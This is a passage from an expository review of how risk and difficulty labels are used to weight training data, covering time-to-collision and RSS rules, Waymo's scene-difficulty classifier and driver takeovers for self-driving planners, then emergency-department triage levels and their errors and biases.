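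We can use these figures to work out where the training weight would go. Time-to-accident flagged nearly every pedestrian, so its precision of about 9% is roughly the share of pedestrians who were critical. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pedestrians, 90 of them critical, and each flagged pedestrian gets a weight of 10 while the others get a weight of 1.

| Label source | Critical pedestrians flagged (of 90) | Ordinary pedestrians flagged (of 910) | Share of total weight on critical pedestrians |
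|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | – | – | 9% |
| Time-to-collision | 3 | 0 | 11% |
| Time-to-accident | 88 | 890 | 9% |
| RSS | 25 | 16 | 23% |
| New pedestrian rule | 40 | 2 | 33% |
| Perfect labels | 90 | 0 | 50% |

Weighting by time-to-collision (TTC) or time-to-accident leaves training almost unchanged, and raising the weight doesn't help in either case. Time-to-accident flags ordinary pedestrians as readily as critical ones, so critical pedestrians' share of the total weight stays at 9% however large a weight flagged pedestrians get. TTC flags only about three pedestrians, so a weight of 1,000 would put nearly three-quarters of the total on them.

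TTC's misses are also systematic, so more data labelled by the same rule would not correct them. It flags people who are already on a collision course but not those who could soon be on one, like the woman at the kerb.

These results depend on the reference labels, which themselves come from rules. If the critical pedestrian labels came from the agreement of three rules, which requires TTC to flag the pedestrian, TTC's recall would have been 1, not 0.03. Most of them must therefore come from the reach rule, which also flags a man walking along the pavement if he could turn into the car's path. Some of the pedestrians that TTC missed were in real danger, but many probably weren't. Its recall measures how far it disagrees with the reach rule, and the new pedestrian rule had an advantage because it also uses reach.

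Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the labels for all road users. The best, a random forest, reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94. However, the researchers chose its decision threshold on the test set and did not tune the hand-written rules in the same way. Because the test set has about a million objects, tuning a single number probably inflates the scores only a little. A more serious concern is that the classifier's inputs are positions, speeds and sizes, which are most of what the labelling rules use. A high score therefore shows that a random forest can reproduce a formula, which is easier than recognising danger.

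### Recorded collisions as the yardstick

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, avoided this circularity. They took four-second stretches of driving from the same simulated accidents and tested how well each rule ranked those that ended in a recorded collision above the rest. Versions of TTC reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69, and RSS reached 0.53, barely better than guessing. A learned score that they trained on these simulations and anchored to a physical formula reached 0.79. Learning from data was not enough by itself, since another learned score, based on ordinary traffic and not trained on these crashes, reached only 0.57.

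RSS looked better on the trips without a collision, where the researchers compared each score with how hard the road users had braked or swerved. RSS had the highest correlation, at 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the researchers' own score. A designer would therefore choose a different rule for labeling narrow escapes than for labeling crashes.

Some versions of TTC assign no risk to a near miss because they use the recorded future and count only an actual overlap between two vehicles. In one example, the distance between two cars fell from 57.8 metres to 3.4, and the rule still gave a risk of zero. When Luo and colleagues shifted a car's path sideways in small steps, from a collision to a clear miss, the same kind of score dropped from 1 to 0 between two positions 2 centimetres apart.

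A model can learn to exploit a sharp cutoff like this. If training penalises a car through such a rule, the car gets no larger penalty for passing a cyclist just beyond the cutoff than for leaving two metres of room. If the wider path is also slower, the reward for progress favours the narrow one.

### A system that trains on the rule

*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse TTC in a system that predicts where road users will go. It scores each recorded trajectory separately on how badly an older model predicts it, how high its collision risk is, and how jerky or sharply turning the movement is. The separate scores distinguish difficulty from risk, because a car can brake predictably for a red light and still come dangerously close to the one in front.

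SAIL uses the risk number in two ways instead of multiplying the loss by it. First, the main network has to predict the number as an extra task, which pushes it to represent risk internally. Second, a small additional network takes all three numbers as input and picks one of four ways to alter the trajectory, such as shifting it or hiding some of its points. The main network then learns to treat the original and the altered copy as the same kind of event.

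SAIL's predictions improved about as much on the 95% of trajectories the rule rated least risky as on the riskiest 1%. At a horizon of six seconds, its average error in the final position was 1.50 metres for the riskiest 1%, which was 9% lower than an earlier model's 1.65 metres. The error was about 3% lower for the riskiest 5% and 8% lower for the remaining 95%. The gains were far more concentrated when Rao and colleagues sorted trajectories by difficulty. That comparison used a different rival model and a two-second horizon, and the error fell by 29% on the hardest 1% and by 5% on the trajectories outside the hardest 5%. SAIL has many other components, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the risk number.

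The risk formula may be part of the reason. It divides the speed at which two road users approach each other by the distance between them, without accounting for whether their paths cross. If two cars pass in opposite lanes at 15 metres per second each, with their centres 3.5 metres apart laterally, the formula reaches about 4.3 per second just before they pass. That is the same value as for a collision less than a quarter of a second away, so ordinary oncoming traffic can fall in the top tier. Rao and colleagues noticed that the riskiest 1% was sometimes easier to predict than the next tier, and suggested that it contained cars steadily following each other at close range. Oncoming traffic fits the formula better, because a car that follows at a steady distance has a closing speed near zero.

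*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also builds its risk measures from inverse TTC and adds the RSS distances. Those distances would catch close following, which TTC misses.

### When people review what the rules flag

Driving rules are usually combined into sets. One widely used set, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), combines collision checks and time to collision with lane keeping, direction of travel, progress and comfort. In *DriveJudge*, an NVIDIA project, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used EPDMS to score recorded human driving, then asked annotators whether the driving in the low-scoring stretches was reasonable in the circumstances.

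Annotators marked only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second windows as failures. In one clip they accepted, the driver crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. The failures included a driver who ran a red light and another who crept too close to pedestrians while turning right.

On 1,083 of these windows, Sun and colleagues tested how well different judges separated reasonable driving from failures.

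| Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EPDMS rules | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1, no training on these labels | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4, no training on these labels | 0.49 |
| DriveJudge-8B, trained on these labels | 0.79 |

Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4, general-purpose models that accept images as well as text, did no better here than the rules. Much of the trouble with the rules was that they applied everywhere, so DriveJudge keeps them but learns when to apply them. A vision-language model decides from the scene which of the seven rules matter, and ordinary code then computes those rules exactly. In a smaller version of the system, this reached 0.78, while a trained model that scored the driving directly reached 0.69.

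However, the comparison puts EPDMS at a disadvantage, because every window was chosen for its low EPDMS score. Any measure will rank windows poorly within such a narrow range of its own scores. On a random sample of traffic, the rules would probably do better than 0.58.

These labels also reflect how well the car was driven rather than how much was at risk. Running a red light at an empty junction is bad driving but may endanger nobody. A driver who passes a child at the kerb slowly and with plenty of room is driving well, though an error there could be fatal. Crossing a double yellow line can be reasonable and still be dangerous. The 15.3% therefore doesn't mean that little was at risk in the other windows.

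The finding still matters for training because some systems take their weights from rules of this family. *CARE-Drive* (2026) trains a model to imitate human drivers. After the first pass through the data, it scores both the human's path and the model's with an earlier version of the same bundle. If the human scores more than 0.01 higher, the scene's raw weight doubles. This weight mixes stakes with difficulty, since it depends on where the model currently falls short. It also treats a slight loss of comfort the same as a crash if each puts the model's score more than 0.01 below the human's.

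Suppose a human driver swerves partly off the road to avoid falling debris. Xu and colleagues at Waymo point out that these rules heavily penalise leaving the road, even when it is the sensible thing to do. The human scores badly, so the gap between the human's score and the model's shrinks or disappears, and the scene keeps its ordinary weight even though it may be among the most useful in the set to imitate.

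### The clips nobody reviews

A language model can also flag critical moments. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score more than 100,000 thirty-second front-camera clips from self-driving test cars on a scale of 1 to 10 for how demanding and unusual each was. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid. The project dropped the rest.

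The 81.72% figure is the precision of the flagging. Its recall is unknown because the experts checked only the flagged clips. Suppose the model flagged 24,000 of 100,000 clips and the experts confirmed about 19,600. If 1,000 of the other 76,000 clips should have been flagged, the model found 95% of the relevant clips. If 20,000 should have been flagged, it found about half. The experts would report 81.72% in both cases.

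Experts can address this by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged clips. If they watched 1,000 and found 20 that belonged in the set, about 1,500 of all the unflagged clips would belong there, and recall would be roughly 93%. The work is tedious because nearly everything in the sample is ordinary driving, and it gives only a rough estimate for rare events. Even if the experts found nothing in 1,000 clips, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 230 missed clips.

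In a dataset like this one, a missed clip never enters the training set, so its weight is zero rather than just lower than it should be.

Experts who applied the same scoring instructions to a random sample of the unflagged clips would still miss some dangerous moments, because the instructions exclude them by definition. An unusual event counts only if it clearly changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes, so a visible hazard that had no effect on the car gets a low score. If a child stood between two parked cars, the driver never noticed, and by luck the child stayed put, the clip would look like normal driving. The rule therefore tends to drop cases where the driver failed to react.

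Waymo's WOD-E2E has the same gap on a larger scale. In one case study, automatic rules and a language model searched about 6.4 million miles of driving and flagged 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept 30% of what they saw, and nobody reviewed the miles that weren't flagged. Engineers had already filtered the nuReasoning clips for interesting events, which raises Gemini's precision, so the 30% doesn't show that Waymo's search is worse.

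### How Waymo's raters worked

For each flagged clip that Waymo's reviewers kept, a rater first watched the whole twenty-second video to understand what happened. The rater then chose the critical frame, the earliest one in which the event was visible to the cameras, and wrote down why they chose it. In that frame, the car had typically just begun to respond.

Next, a prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths for the following five seconds, and software narrowed them down to about a dozen. The rater picked three different paths from this set, and at least one had to be appropriate. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a safety or legal violation or a slow reaction, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together.

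The scores carefully record which path is better, but they are a poor measure of harm. Under the written scheme, a path whose only fault is a collision would score 8, the same as one whose only fault is an illegal turn. Both would be above 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. In practice, a collision would often come with a slow reaction or another fault, and raters could then use their discretion. But the scale doesn't specify how much worse it is to hit a person than to cross a solid line.

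The raters also had hindsight, because their tool showed how each candidate path would interact with what the other road users went on to do. If the pedestrian at the kerb stayed there, a path that passed close to her at full speed would look fine, although a driver could not have known she would stay.

Teams have already used these ratings as a training signal. Poutine, a model with one of the best results on Waymo's public leaderboard, was trained by reinforcement learning on a score that compares its chosen path with the three rated paths. A path far from all three gets a 4, whether it leads into a wall or takes a safe route that no rater had picked. The ratings cover only the validation and test clips, fewer than 2,000 in all.

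## Driving scenes scored by a classifier trained on human judgements

Engineers can train a classifier on people's judgements of a sample of driving clips and use it to score the rest, instead of writing a scoring rule. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) did this at Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They then used the scores to train a planner, the software that decides where the car goes, and counted its collisions.

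### From a simulated failure to a score

Waymo tests new planners on recorded drives. A simulator lets the planner control the car for a short stretch of a recording and shows whether the car would have crashed. People review a selection of these runs. A run counts as a failure if it ended in a collision or near-miss for which the planner was responsible. Waymo already collected this information to find faults, so the labels needed no new data.

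The responsibility condition makes the label partly a measure of blame. If a speeding driver runs a red light and hits the car, the crash does not count as a planner failure, however bad it is. Engineers whose planner is being tested would also look better if reviewers blamed other drivers more often, though nothing in the paper suggests this happened.

The classifier learned from 5,600 failures and 80,000 runs without one. Real failures are so rare that the researchers had discarded all but a tiny fraction of the uneventful runs. The classifier's input comes from two overhead pictures of the recording, one showing the car's own path and the other showing the road and everyone else on it. The input doesn't identify which planner was driving. Because the labels came from several planners in different areas, the classifier's score from 0 to 1 reflects how hard a scene is for planners in general.

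Bronstein and colleagues do not report the classifier's precision or recall, or how often reviewers agreed. Their evidence that the score works is indirect. A new planner, built quite differently from those that produced the labels, crashed more often in scenes with higher scores. It also left the road and missed its route more often in those scenes, although the labels covered only collisions and near-misses.

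### Ten buckets

The researchers scored more than 5 million ten-second segments, cut from over 14,000 hours of driving, and sorted them into ten equal buckets. The average score was 0.013 in the bottom bucket and 0.573 in the top one. During training, the program picks a bucket with a set probability and takes a segment from it, so the stakes weight is a sampling rate. The buckets also made sampling practical, because the dataset was too large to access individual segments at will.

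They tried three schemes, each using a tenth as much data as the full set:

- *Highest-10%* uses only the top bucket.
- *Uniform-10%* weights each bucket by the range of scores it covers. The top bucket runs from 0.407 to 0.939, more than half of the whole range, so it supplies 57% of the samples.
- *Geometric-schedule-10%* starts with equal weights and moves gradually towards weights proportional to each bucket's average score. The top bucket's share rises from 10% to about 34%.

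The planner learned to imitate recorded expert driving. The researchers trained each version ten times and tested it on 20,000 randomly drawn segments. Route progress is the distance the planner covered along its route as a share of the expert's distance.

| Training data | Collisions | Left the road | Any failure | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 0.67% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
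| Highest-10% | 1.23% | 0.74% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Uniform-10% | 1.17% | 0.75% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Geometric-schedule-10% | 1.25% | 0.74% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Lowest bucket only | 4.15% | 0.98% | 5.91% | 81.9% |

The three weighted versions had 17% to 22% fewer collisions than the random tenth. That drop is much larger than the noise, but the differences between the three schemes are not. Training on the full dataset gave a collision rate of 1.46%, so using ten times as much ordinary driving as the random tenth made almost no difference.

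The weighted planners also covered less ground. The gap was small in this test, where other road users repeated their recorded movements, but much larger in a test on busier scenes, where some of the other vehicles could react. In that second test, the planner trained on a random tenth covered 84.6% of the expert's distance, and the weighted planner, Uniform-10%, covered 75.5%. The weighted planner still had fewer collisions (1.16% against 1.47%), but this may be partly because it drove less far. The researchers could not explain the difference in distance.

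Heavy oversampling also made the planner worse at easy driving, because it left too few ordinary scenes in the training data. On the easier buckets, Highest-10% and Uniform-10% did about as well as the random tenth or worse, and were especially likely to miss the route or leave the road. Training on the top and bottom buckets together fixed most of this, with 1.28% collisions and 2.94% failures of any kind, though it used twice as much data. Training on only the top 1% of segments raised the overall failure rate to 3.66%, which is worse than random sampling.

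A further experiment helps explain the gain. Every thousand steps, the researchers reset the bucket probabilities so that buckets with a higher loss came up more often. In some versions they then undid the effect on the average by reducing the weight of each segment, so that segments from a bucket that came up five times as often as it should counted a fifth as much. At the stronger of two settings, the planner had a collision rate of 1.06% without this correction, the lowest of any version, and 1.99% with it. So hard scenes had to count for more in total, not just appear more often. The correction also makes training noisier, which could account for part of the gap.

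### A likely scrape and an unlikely death

The score measures difficulty rather than harm, and Bronstein and colleagues list adding severity to the labels as a possible improvement.

Suppose a perfect classifier scores two scenes. In one, the car squeezes past a parked van, and planners scrape the van in 1% of runs. In the other, the car drives fast past a school gate, and planners hit and kill a child in one of every 2,000 runs. Suppose also that a death is 1,000 times as bad as a scrape, and that the researchers kept one in a hundred of the uneventful runs. Discarding the rest multiplies the odds of failure in the training data by 100, as would giving failures a class weight of 100.

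| | Parked van | School gate |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of failure | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harm if it happens | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Bucket, from the easiest | 10th | 4th |
| Bucket's share of samples under Uniform-10% | 57% | 2% |

The school gate scene has 50 times the expected harm of the van scene, but the van scene appears in the planner's training about 27 times as often. Under Highest-10%, the school gate scene never appears. More labels would not help, because the classifier correctly predicts what it was trained to predict, which is not expected harm.

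The score also depends on how earlier planners drove. If they had all driven slowly past the school gate and left plenty of room, none would have failed and the scene would score close to zero. For a newer planner that drives faster, the scene would be more dangerous than the score suggests. The labels came from data collected more than six months before the planner's own training data, and the risk of this mismatch grows as planners change.

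### Bad calibration and bad ranking

In the example, a 1% chance of failure gets a score of 0.50. The researchers left the real scores uncalibrated too, because failures are so rare in ordinary driving that fitting the scores to the true rate was numerically unstable.

Sorting segments into buckets depends only on the order of their scores, so squaring every score would leave each segment in the same bucket. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on calibration, but this is strictly true only of Highest-10%, because the other two schemes take the bucket weights from the scores themselves. Under Uniform-10%, squaring the scores would raise the top bucket's share from 57% to 81%.

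A bad ranking is harder to deal with, because no set of bucket weights can separate one dangerous scene from the rest of its bucket. To show the planner the school gate more often, a designer would have to raise the weight of the whole fourth bucket, which holds about 500,000 segments, nearly all of them harmless.

Adding severity would fix that ranking, but the scores would then need to be calibrated. In the example, a scene with a 50% chance of a scrape would score 0.99, and one with a 1% chance would score 0.50. The first scene is 50 times as likely to end in a scrape, but its score is only about twice as high. A designer who multiplied these scores by the harm would give far too much weight to the less likely failure.

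### The same score in later work

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used the difficulty score to select training data for a different kind of planner. The paper describes the score as a proxy for how rare a situation is, on the grounds that challenging scenes are usually less common. So a label that was originally a judgement about whether a planner had caused a collision was used as a measure of difficulty and then of rarity.

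The planner combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The reward penalises it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The penalty depends on distance and not on speed, so at any given moment, touching a parked car at walking pace incurs the same penalty as hitting one at 50 kilometres an hour. Neither the reward nor the choice of scenes therefore takes severity into account.

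| Training data | Failures, hardest 1% of test scenes | Failures, all test scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Top 10% by score | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| Top 1% by score | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

A failure here is a collision or leaving the road. Training on the top tenth made the planner safer on both test sets but reduced its progress by nearly 8 points. Training on the top 1% lost almost all of the safety gain and made progress much worse, though results varied widely between the three runs. It did more harm to a planner that learned only by copying recorded actions, whose failure rate across all test scenes was 6.85%, compared with 4.35% when it trained on everything.

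In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues countered the lost progress by adding a small reward for moving along the route. The planner got significantly further without becoming much less safe, but a large reward made it less safe.

### Takeovers as labels

Supervised self-driving cars produce another kind of human label. When the person behind the wheel takes control, the log records a moment when they thought the car was making a mistake, so nobody has to review the clip afterwards to label it.

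A label based on takeovers depends on how cautious the supervising driver is. Suppose two people supervise identical cars on equally dangerous roads, and one takes over 40 times in a thousand kilometres and the other 5 times. If each takeover gets the same extra weight in training, the first driver's roads get eight times as much extra weight. This may average out over a large fleet, but not if the cautious drivers tend to work in the same district or on the night shift. Companies also have a reason to want fewer takeovers, because kilometres driven per takeover is a common measure of progress. If they pressed drivers to take over less often, the training data would lose labels.

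Takeovers also differ greatly in what is at stake. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems in the raw logs, and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. One driver took over because the car was missing a right turn and another because it was giving a street cleaner too little room, but both takeovers get the same label.

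Drivers also react late, or step in when the car's plan was fine. A planner that copies the recording learns the late reaction along with the correction. Ren and colleagues therefore made versions of each correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations on the car's own plans, and trained a second model to choose among them. They replaced the recorded path only when an alternative scored clearly higher, which happened in about a third of the samples from the six seconds before a takeover.

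The original planner succeeded in 70.9% of 587 reconstructed road scenes. A planner that copied the recordings succeeded in 75.3%, and one trained on the corrected paths succeeded in 81.6%. Replacing the recorded path much more freely, in 78% of cases, lowered success by about 2 points. Takeovers are useful labels, but training works better when they are not all taken as proof that the car was wrong.

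*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter out what it calls casual takeovers, where the planner had done nothing wrong. The method looks for another road user whose behavior was rare in the planner's training data, such as a pedestrian who speeds up when most would yield. If it finds none, it discards the takeover. It correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving, which stood in for casual takeovers. However, it would also discard a takeover in a familiar situation that the planner handles badly.

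How much the planner improved depended heavily on which moment was labeled as the start of the trouble. When Zhou and colleagues began the training scenes at the takeover itself, the planner barely improved, because the mistake had come earlier. When they picked the starting moment at random, the planner learned to stop rather than to drive safely. In tests where a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, it collided in only 12% but got stuck in another 39%. With the moment their method identified, it had no collisions and passed 82%.

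A fixed rule can remove the differences between drivers. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system called TakeVLA on takeovers in a simulator, where the "driver" who takes over is a program with access to the exact position of everything. It takes over if a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, if the car should be slowing down behind another vehicle but hasn't done so for half a second, or if the car is stuck in traffic. The program applies the same criteria every time, but its one-second rule, like other time-to-collision rules, detects some dangers very late. Gao and colleagues partly made up for this by also training on the second before each takeover, with text that warned of what was coming.

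They also varied how much of the training data came from takeovers. The planner did best at 20%, with a driving score of 87.3 out of 100, compared with 84.8 before this training. Its score fell steadily as the share grew beyond that, and was lowest at 100%.

### Newer ways to choose dangerous scenes

Recent studies give reason to doubt that dangerous or difficult scenes are necessarily useful to train on. In *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Li, Li and Chen (2026) scored 5,148 scenes with a formula based on distance, time-to-collision and the number of conflicting paths, and gave the highest-scoring scenes up to three times the weight. The planner's average error was 1.82 metres with this weighting and 1.77 metres without it, a difference well within the noise.

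They then scored each scene by how much training on it should reduce the average error on held-out scenes. These scores had almost no correlation with the first set (−0.014). The formula gives a high score to a busy road where everyone keeps to their lane, but a model learns little from that scene and can learn a lot from a sharp turn on an empty road. Weighting by the new scores brought the error down to 1.70 metres. This was significantly better than weighting by the formula, but not significantly better than using no weights, and the researchers trained each version only three times. They also measured distance from the expert's path, not collisions, so their result is weak evidence about the most harmful errors.

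Training on only the top 20% of scenes by the new score more than doubled the error, to 3.69 metres. At Waymo, training on only the top 10% had worked fairly well. The difference may be partly due to the amount of data, since Waymo's top 10% contained about half a million segments and the top 20% here contained about a thousand scenes.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, chose training scenes without scoring them. They trained planners on many mixes of scenes, kept the mixes that produced the best planners, and repeated this for 12 rounds. The winning sequence moved from dense traffic to smooth driving, then to fast traffic, unusual road layouts and wide safety margins, rather than getting steadily harder or riskier. Training on a fixed version of that sequence produced a score of 82.7 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety, efficiency and compliance with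 traffic rules, compared with 79.8 for training that went from easy to hard and 80.1 for training on deliberately dangerous scenes.

The planner trained on dangerous scenes still did well on collisions. On one of the two test sets, it collided in 20.0% of scenes, compared with 21.9% for the planner trained on the winning sequence, though it collided more often than that planner on the other set. A designer who cares mainly about crashes might reasonably choose differently from one who wants the best overall score.

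Other teams generate dangerous scenes instead of searching for them. *CriticalScenes* (2026), for example, turns ordinary recordings into near-crashes and adds a safe way out for the planner to copy. It reports that this cut one planner's collision rate in simulated driving from 52.7% to 28.2%, but helped another only modestly.

Dangerous scenes seem to help more when they target a particular planner's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares such tailored scenes with scenes built from general rules. For one planner, the rule-based scenes lowered the collision rate from 37.5% to 34.3%, and the tailored ones lowered it to 19.2%. For another, the rate fell from 28.0% to 17.9% with rule-based scenes and to 12.2% with tailored ones. Performance in normal driving hardly dropped. Waymo deliberately averaged its score over many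 planners so that it would carry over to new ones, and these results suggest that such a score misses much of what a given planner most needs to practise. However, tailored scenes must be remade for each planner, and they are even more clearly a measure of difficulty than Waymo's score is.

Later work also found a need to mix in ordinary driving. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) found that too much collision data made its planner perform worse on the original driving data, while too little left it unable to handle dangerous situations.

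Severity has played only a small role. *CoopDistill* (2026), which trains cars to coordinate with each other, picks hard scenes by priority, with collisions first, then other failures, then long delays. It mixes these with new scenes and raises the share of hard scenes as training goes on. This ordering ranks a crash above a traffic jam, but a crash that scrapes a bumper still counts as much as one that kills someone.

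## Emergency departments and the urgency levels nurses assign

Records of visits to American emergency departments almost always include a human judgement of how much was at risk, which driving logs rarely do. A nurse assesses each patient on arrival and records an urgency level from 1 to 5, which largely determines who is seen first. Researchers who train models to do this sorting, called *triage*, can copy the levels from hospital records. They often use each level both as the answer the model should give and as the stakes label that sets the penalty for a wrong answer.

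### How a nurse chooses a level

Two emergency physicians devised the *Emergency Severity Index* in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of American emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? Someone who has stopped breathing gets level 1.
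2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? Any of these means level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. All laboratory tests together count as one resource and an X-ray counts as another, but tablets and crutches don't count.
4. Are the vital signs worrying? If an adult heading for level 3, 4 or 5 has a heart rate above 100, for example, the nurse considers a higher level.

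Nurses assign levels 1 and 2 by judging danger, but they assign levels 3 to 5 mostly by expected workload. A patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray gets level 3 and one who needs only an X-ray gets level 4, even though a mistake might harm both equally. The first validation study, *Reliability and validity of a new five-level triage instrument* (2000), compared the levels with patients' use of resources and need for a hospital bed.

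Emergency department records are attractive as training data because public datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of visits, each with an urgency level, vital signs and a short description of the complaint. Researchers don't have to pay anyone to grade them.

But the levels depend heavily on judgement. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses chose the right level 59% of the time and answered the high-risk question correctly about 43% of the time. It also warns that nurses in crowded departments tend to choose levels to fit the available beds. A level 3 then partly reflects how full the department was, which a model cannot infer from the patient's vital signs. Colleagues sometimes press nurses to lower a level for the same reason, which is close to the deliberate gaming described in the next section.

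### Five million visits compared with later treatment

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked the urgency levels nurses assigned in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. There were too many charts to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules for judging each level by the treatment that followed.

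They first ranked treatments by how critical each was. The highest rank was lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival, such as ventilation, a blood transfusion or transfer to intensive care. The second rank included the same treatments given later in the visit and certain urgent drugs. In the table below, "critical treatment" means either rank.

| Recorded level | Too low if the patient | Too high if the patient |
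|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | used fewer than two resources and had no critical treatment |
| 2 | had lifesaving treatment within an hour | used fewer than two resources |
| 3 | had any critical treatment | used fewer than two resources |
| 4 | used two or more resources, had any ranked treatment or stayed in hospital | used no resources |
| 5 | used any resource, had any ranked treatment or stayed in hospital | – |

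The clinicians revised the rules using more than 400 charts. They then reviewed 200 more without knowing the rules' results, and agreed with those results in 96% of cases.

By these rules, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. The level was too low in 3.3% (*undertriage*) and too high in 28.9% (*overtriage*). Undertriage looks rare because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who had a critical treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients in septic shock. Even among the sickest patients, who had lifesaving treatment within an hour, nurses had put 14.1% at level 3 or a less urgent level.

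At these rates, about 31 of every 1,000 visits involved a critical treatment. Nurses put about 20 of those 31 patients at level 1 or 2, along with about 161 others. The top two levels therefore had a recall of 66% and a precision of about 11% for critical illness. The low precision is partly intentional, because level 2 covers people who might deteriorate as well as those who do.

Suppose a designer gives levels 1 and 2 a weight of 10 and the other levels a weight of 1. The 11 critical patients whom nurses missed would each count as much as someone with a sore throat, and together would make up about 0.4% of the total weight. Moving just those 11 to level 2 would raise their share to about 4%.

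The error rates also varied between hospitals, threefold for undertriage and 2.5-fold for overtriage. A model trained on one hospital's records may therefore learn a different standard from one trained on another's. Some of the variation may come from doctors rather than nurses, because where doctors order more tests, more patients use two resources and fewer count as overtriaged.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) followed up on almost the same visits in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* and found that high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care if they were undertriaged than if nurses recognised their acuity. Staff keep watching patients after triage and can correct a mistake, which may be why the delay is so short, but nobody goes back to correct the urgency level in a training set.

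### Which patients get the wrong level

The 2023 analysis by Sax and colleagues also compared groups of patients, adjusting for factors including the hospital, vital signs and other illnesses. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Black men had a 41.0% higher risk of undertriage than white women and a 9.9% higher risk of overtriage. Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same risk of undertriage as white patients.

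Women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men. People who took insulin or a similar diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk than those who didn't, and patients with many other illnesses had a 22% higher risk than those with few. Patients from outside Kaiser's health plan, whose histories were less complete, had a 15% higher risk than members.

The absolute differences are smaller than these percentages may suggest. Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by white patients. But the difference is systematic, so training on more records from the same hospitals would not remove it.

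### Judging nurses with hindsight

The clinicians' rules use facts that nobody had at triage. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes the nurse knew exactly what care each patient would need. If a patient arrives stable and collapses two hours later, the rules count level 3 as a mistake even if there was no sign of trouble on arrival.

The urgent drug most often given to patients undertriaged at level 3 was concentrated sugar solution, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it took insulin or a similar diabetes drug. The treatment record alone doesn't show whether a patient arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse could have detected or developed it during a long wait without food.

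The rules also treat overly cautious ratings more leniently than overly optimistic ones. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same mild chest pain, all have two kinds of tests, and 5 need a critical treatment later in the day. Under the rules, a nurse who records level 3 for everyone makes five errors, while one who records level 2 for everyone makes none. The rules cannot detect when a nurse assigns level 2 to a patient who belonged at level 3 if that patient used two resources. The true rate of overtriage could therefore be higher than 28.9%.

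The level a nurse records can also influence the treatment later used to check whether that level was right. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, cite evidence that the level affects which resources physicians use and whom they admit. For example, if a doctor orders an extra scan because the chart shows a level 2, that scan then counts as evidence that level 2 was correct.

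Hinson and colleagues used a different standard at a hospital in Brazil, where physicians entered a second urgency level at the end of each visit. After combining the five levels into three, the researchers found errors in about 17% of 96,071 visits. The physicians also had hindsight, since they knew which tests the patient had needed and what had happened.

Almost all of this evidence concerns older versions of the index. Version 5, released in 2023, kept the basic procedure but dropped two questions from the high-risk step, partly so that nurses would stop considering whether a bed was free. It also puts more emphasis on abnormal vital signs and on bias. No published study appears to have measured whether nurses choose levels more accurately with version 5. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), a large study of children, examined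 version 4. Even if version 5 works better, many of the records available for training predate it.

### Training with a larger penalty for undertriage

In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of hospital records, MIMIC-IV-ED and MC-MED. MIMIC-IV-ED contains 418,100 adult visits. The model uses a patient's vital signs, age, means of arrival and main complaint to estimate the probability of each of the five urgency levels. It can leave a case to a person if its confidence is low.

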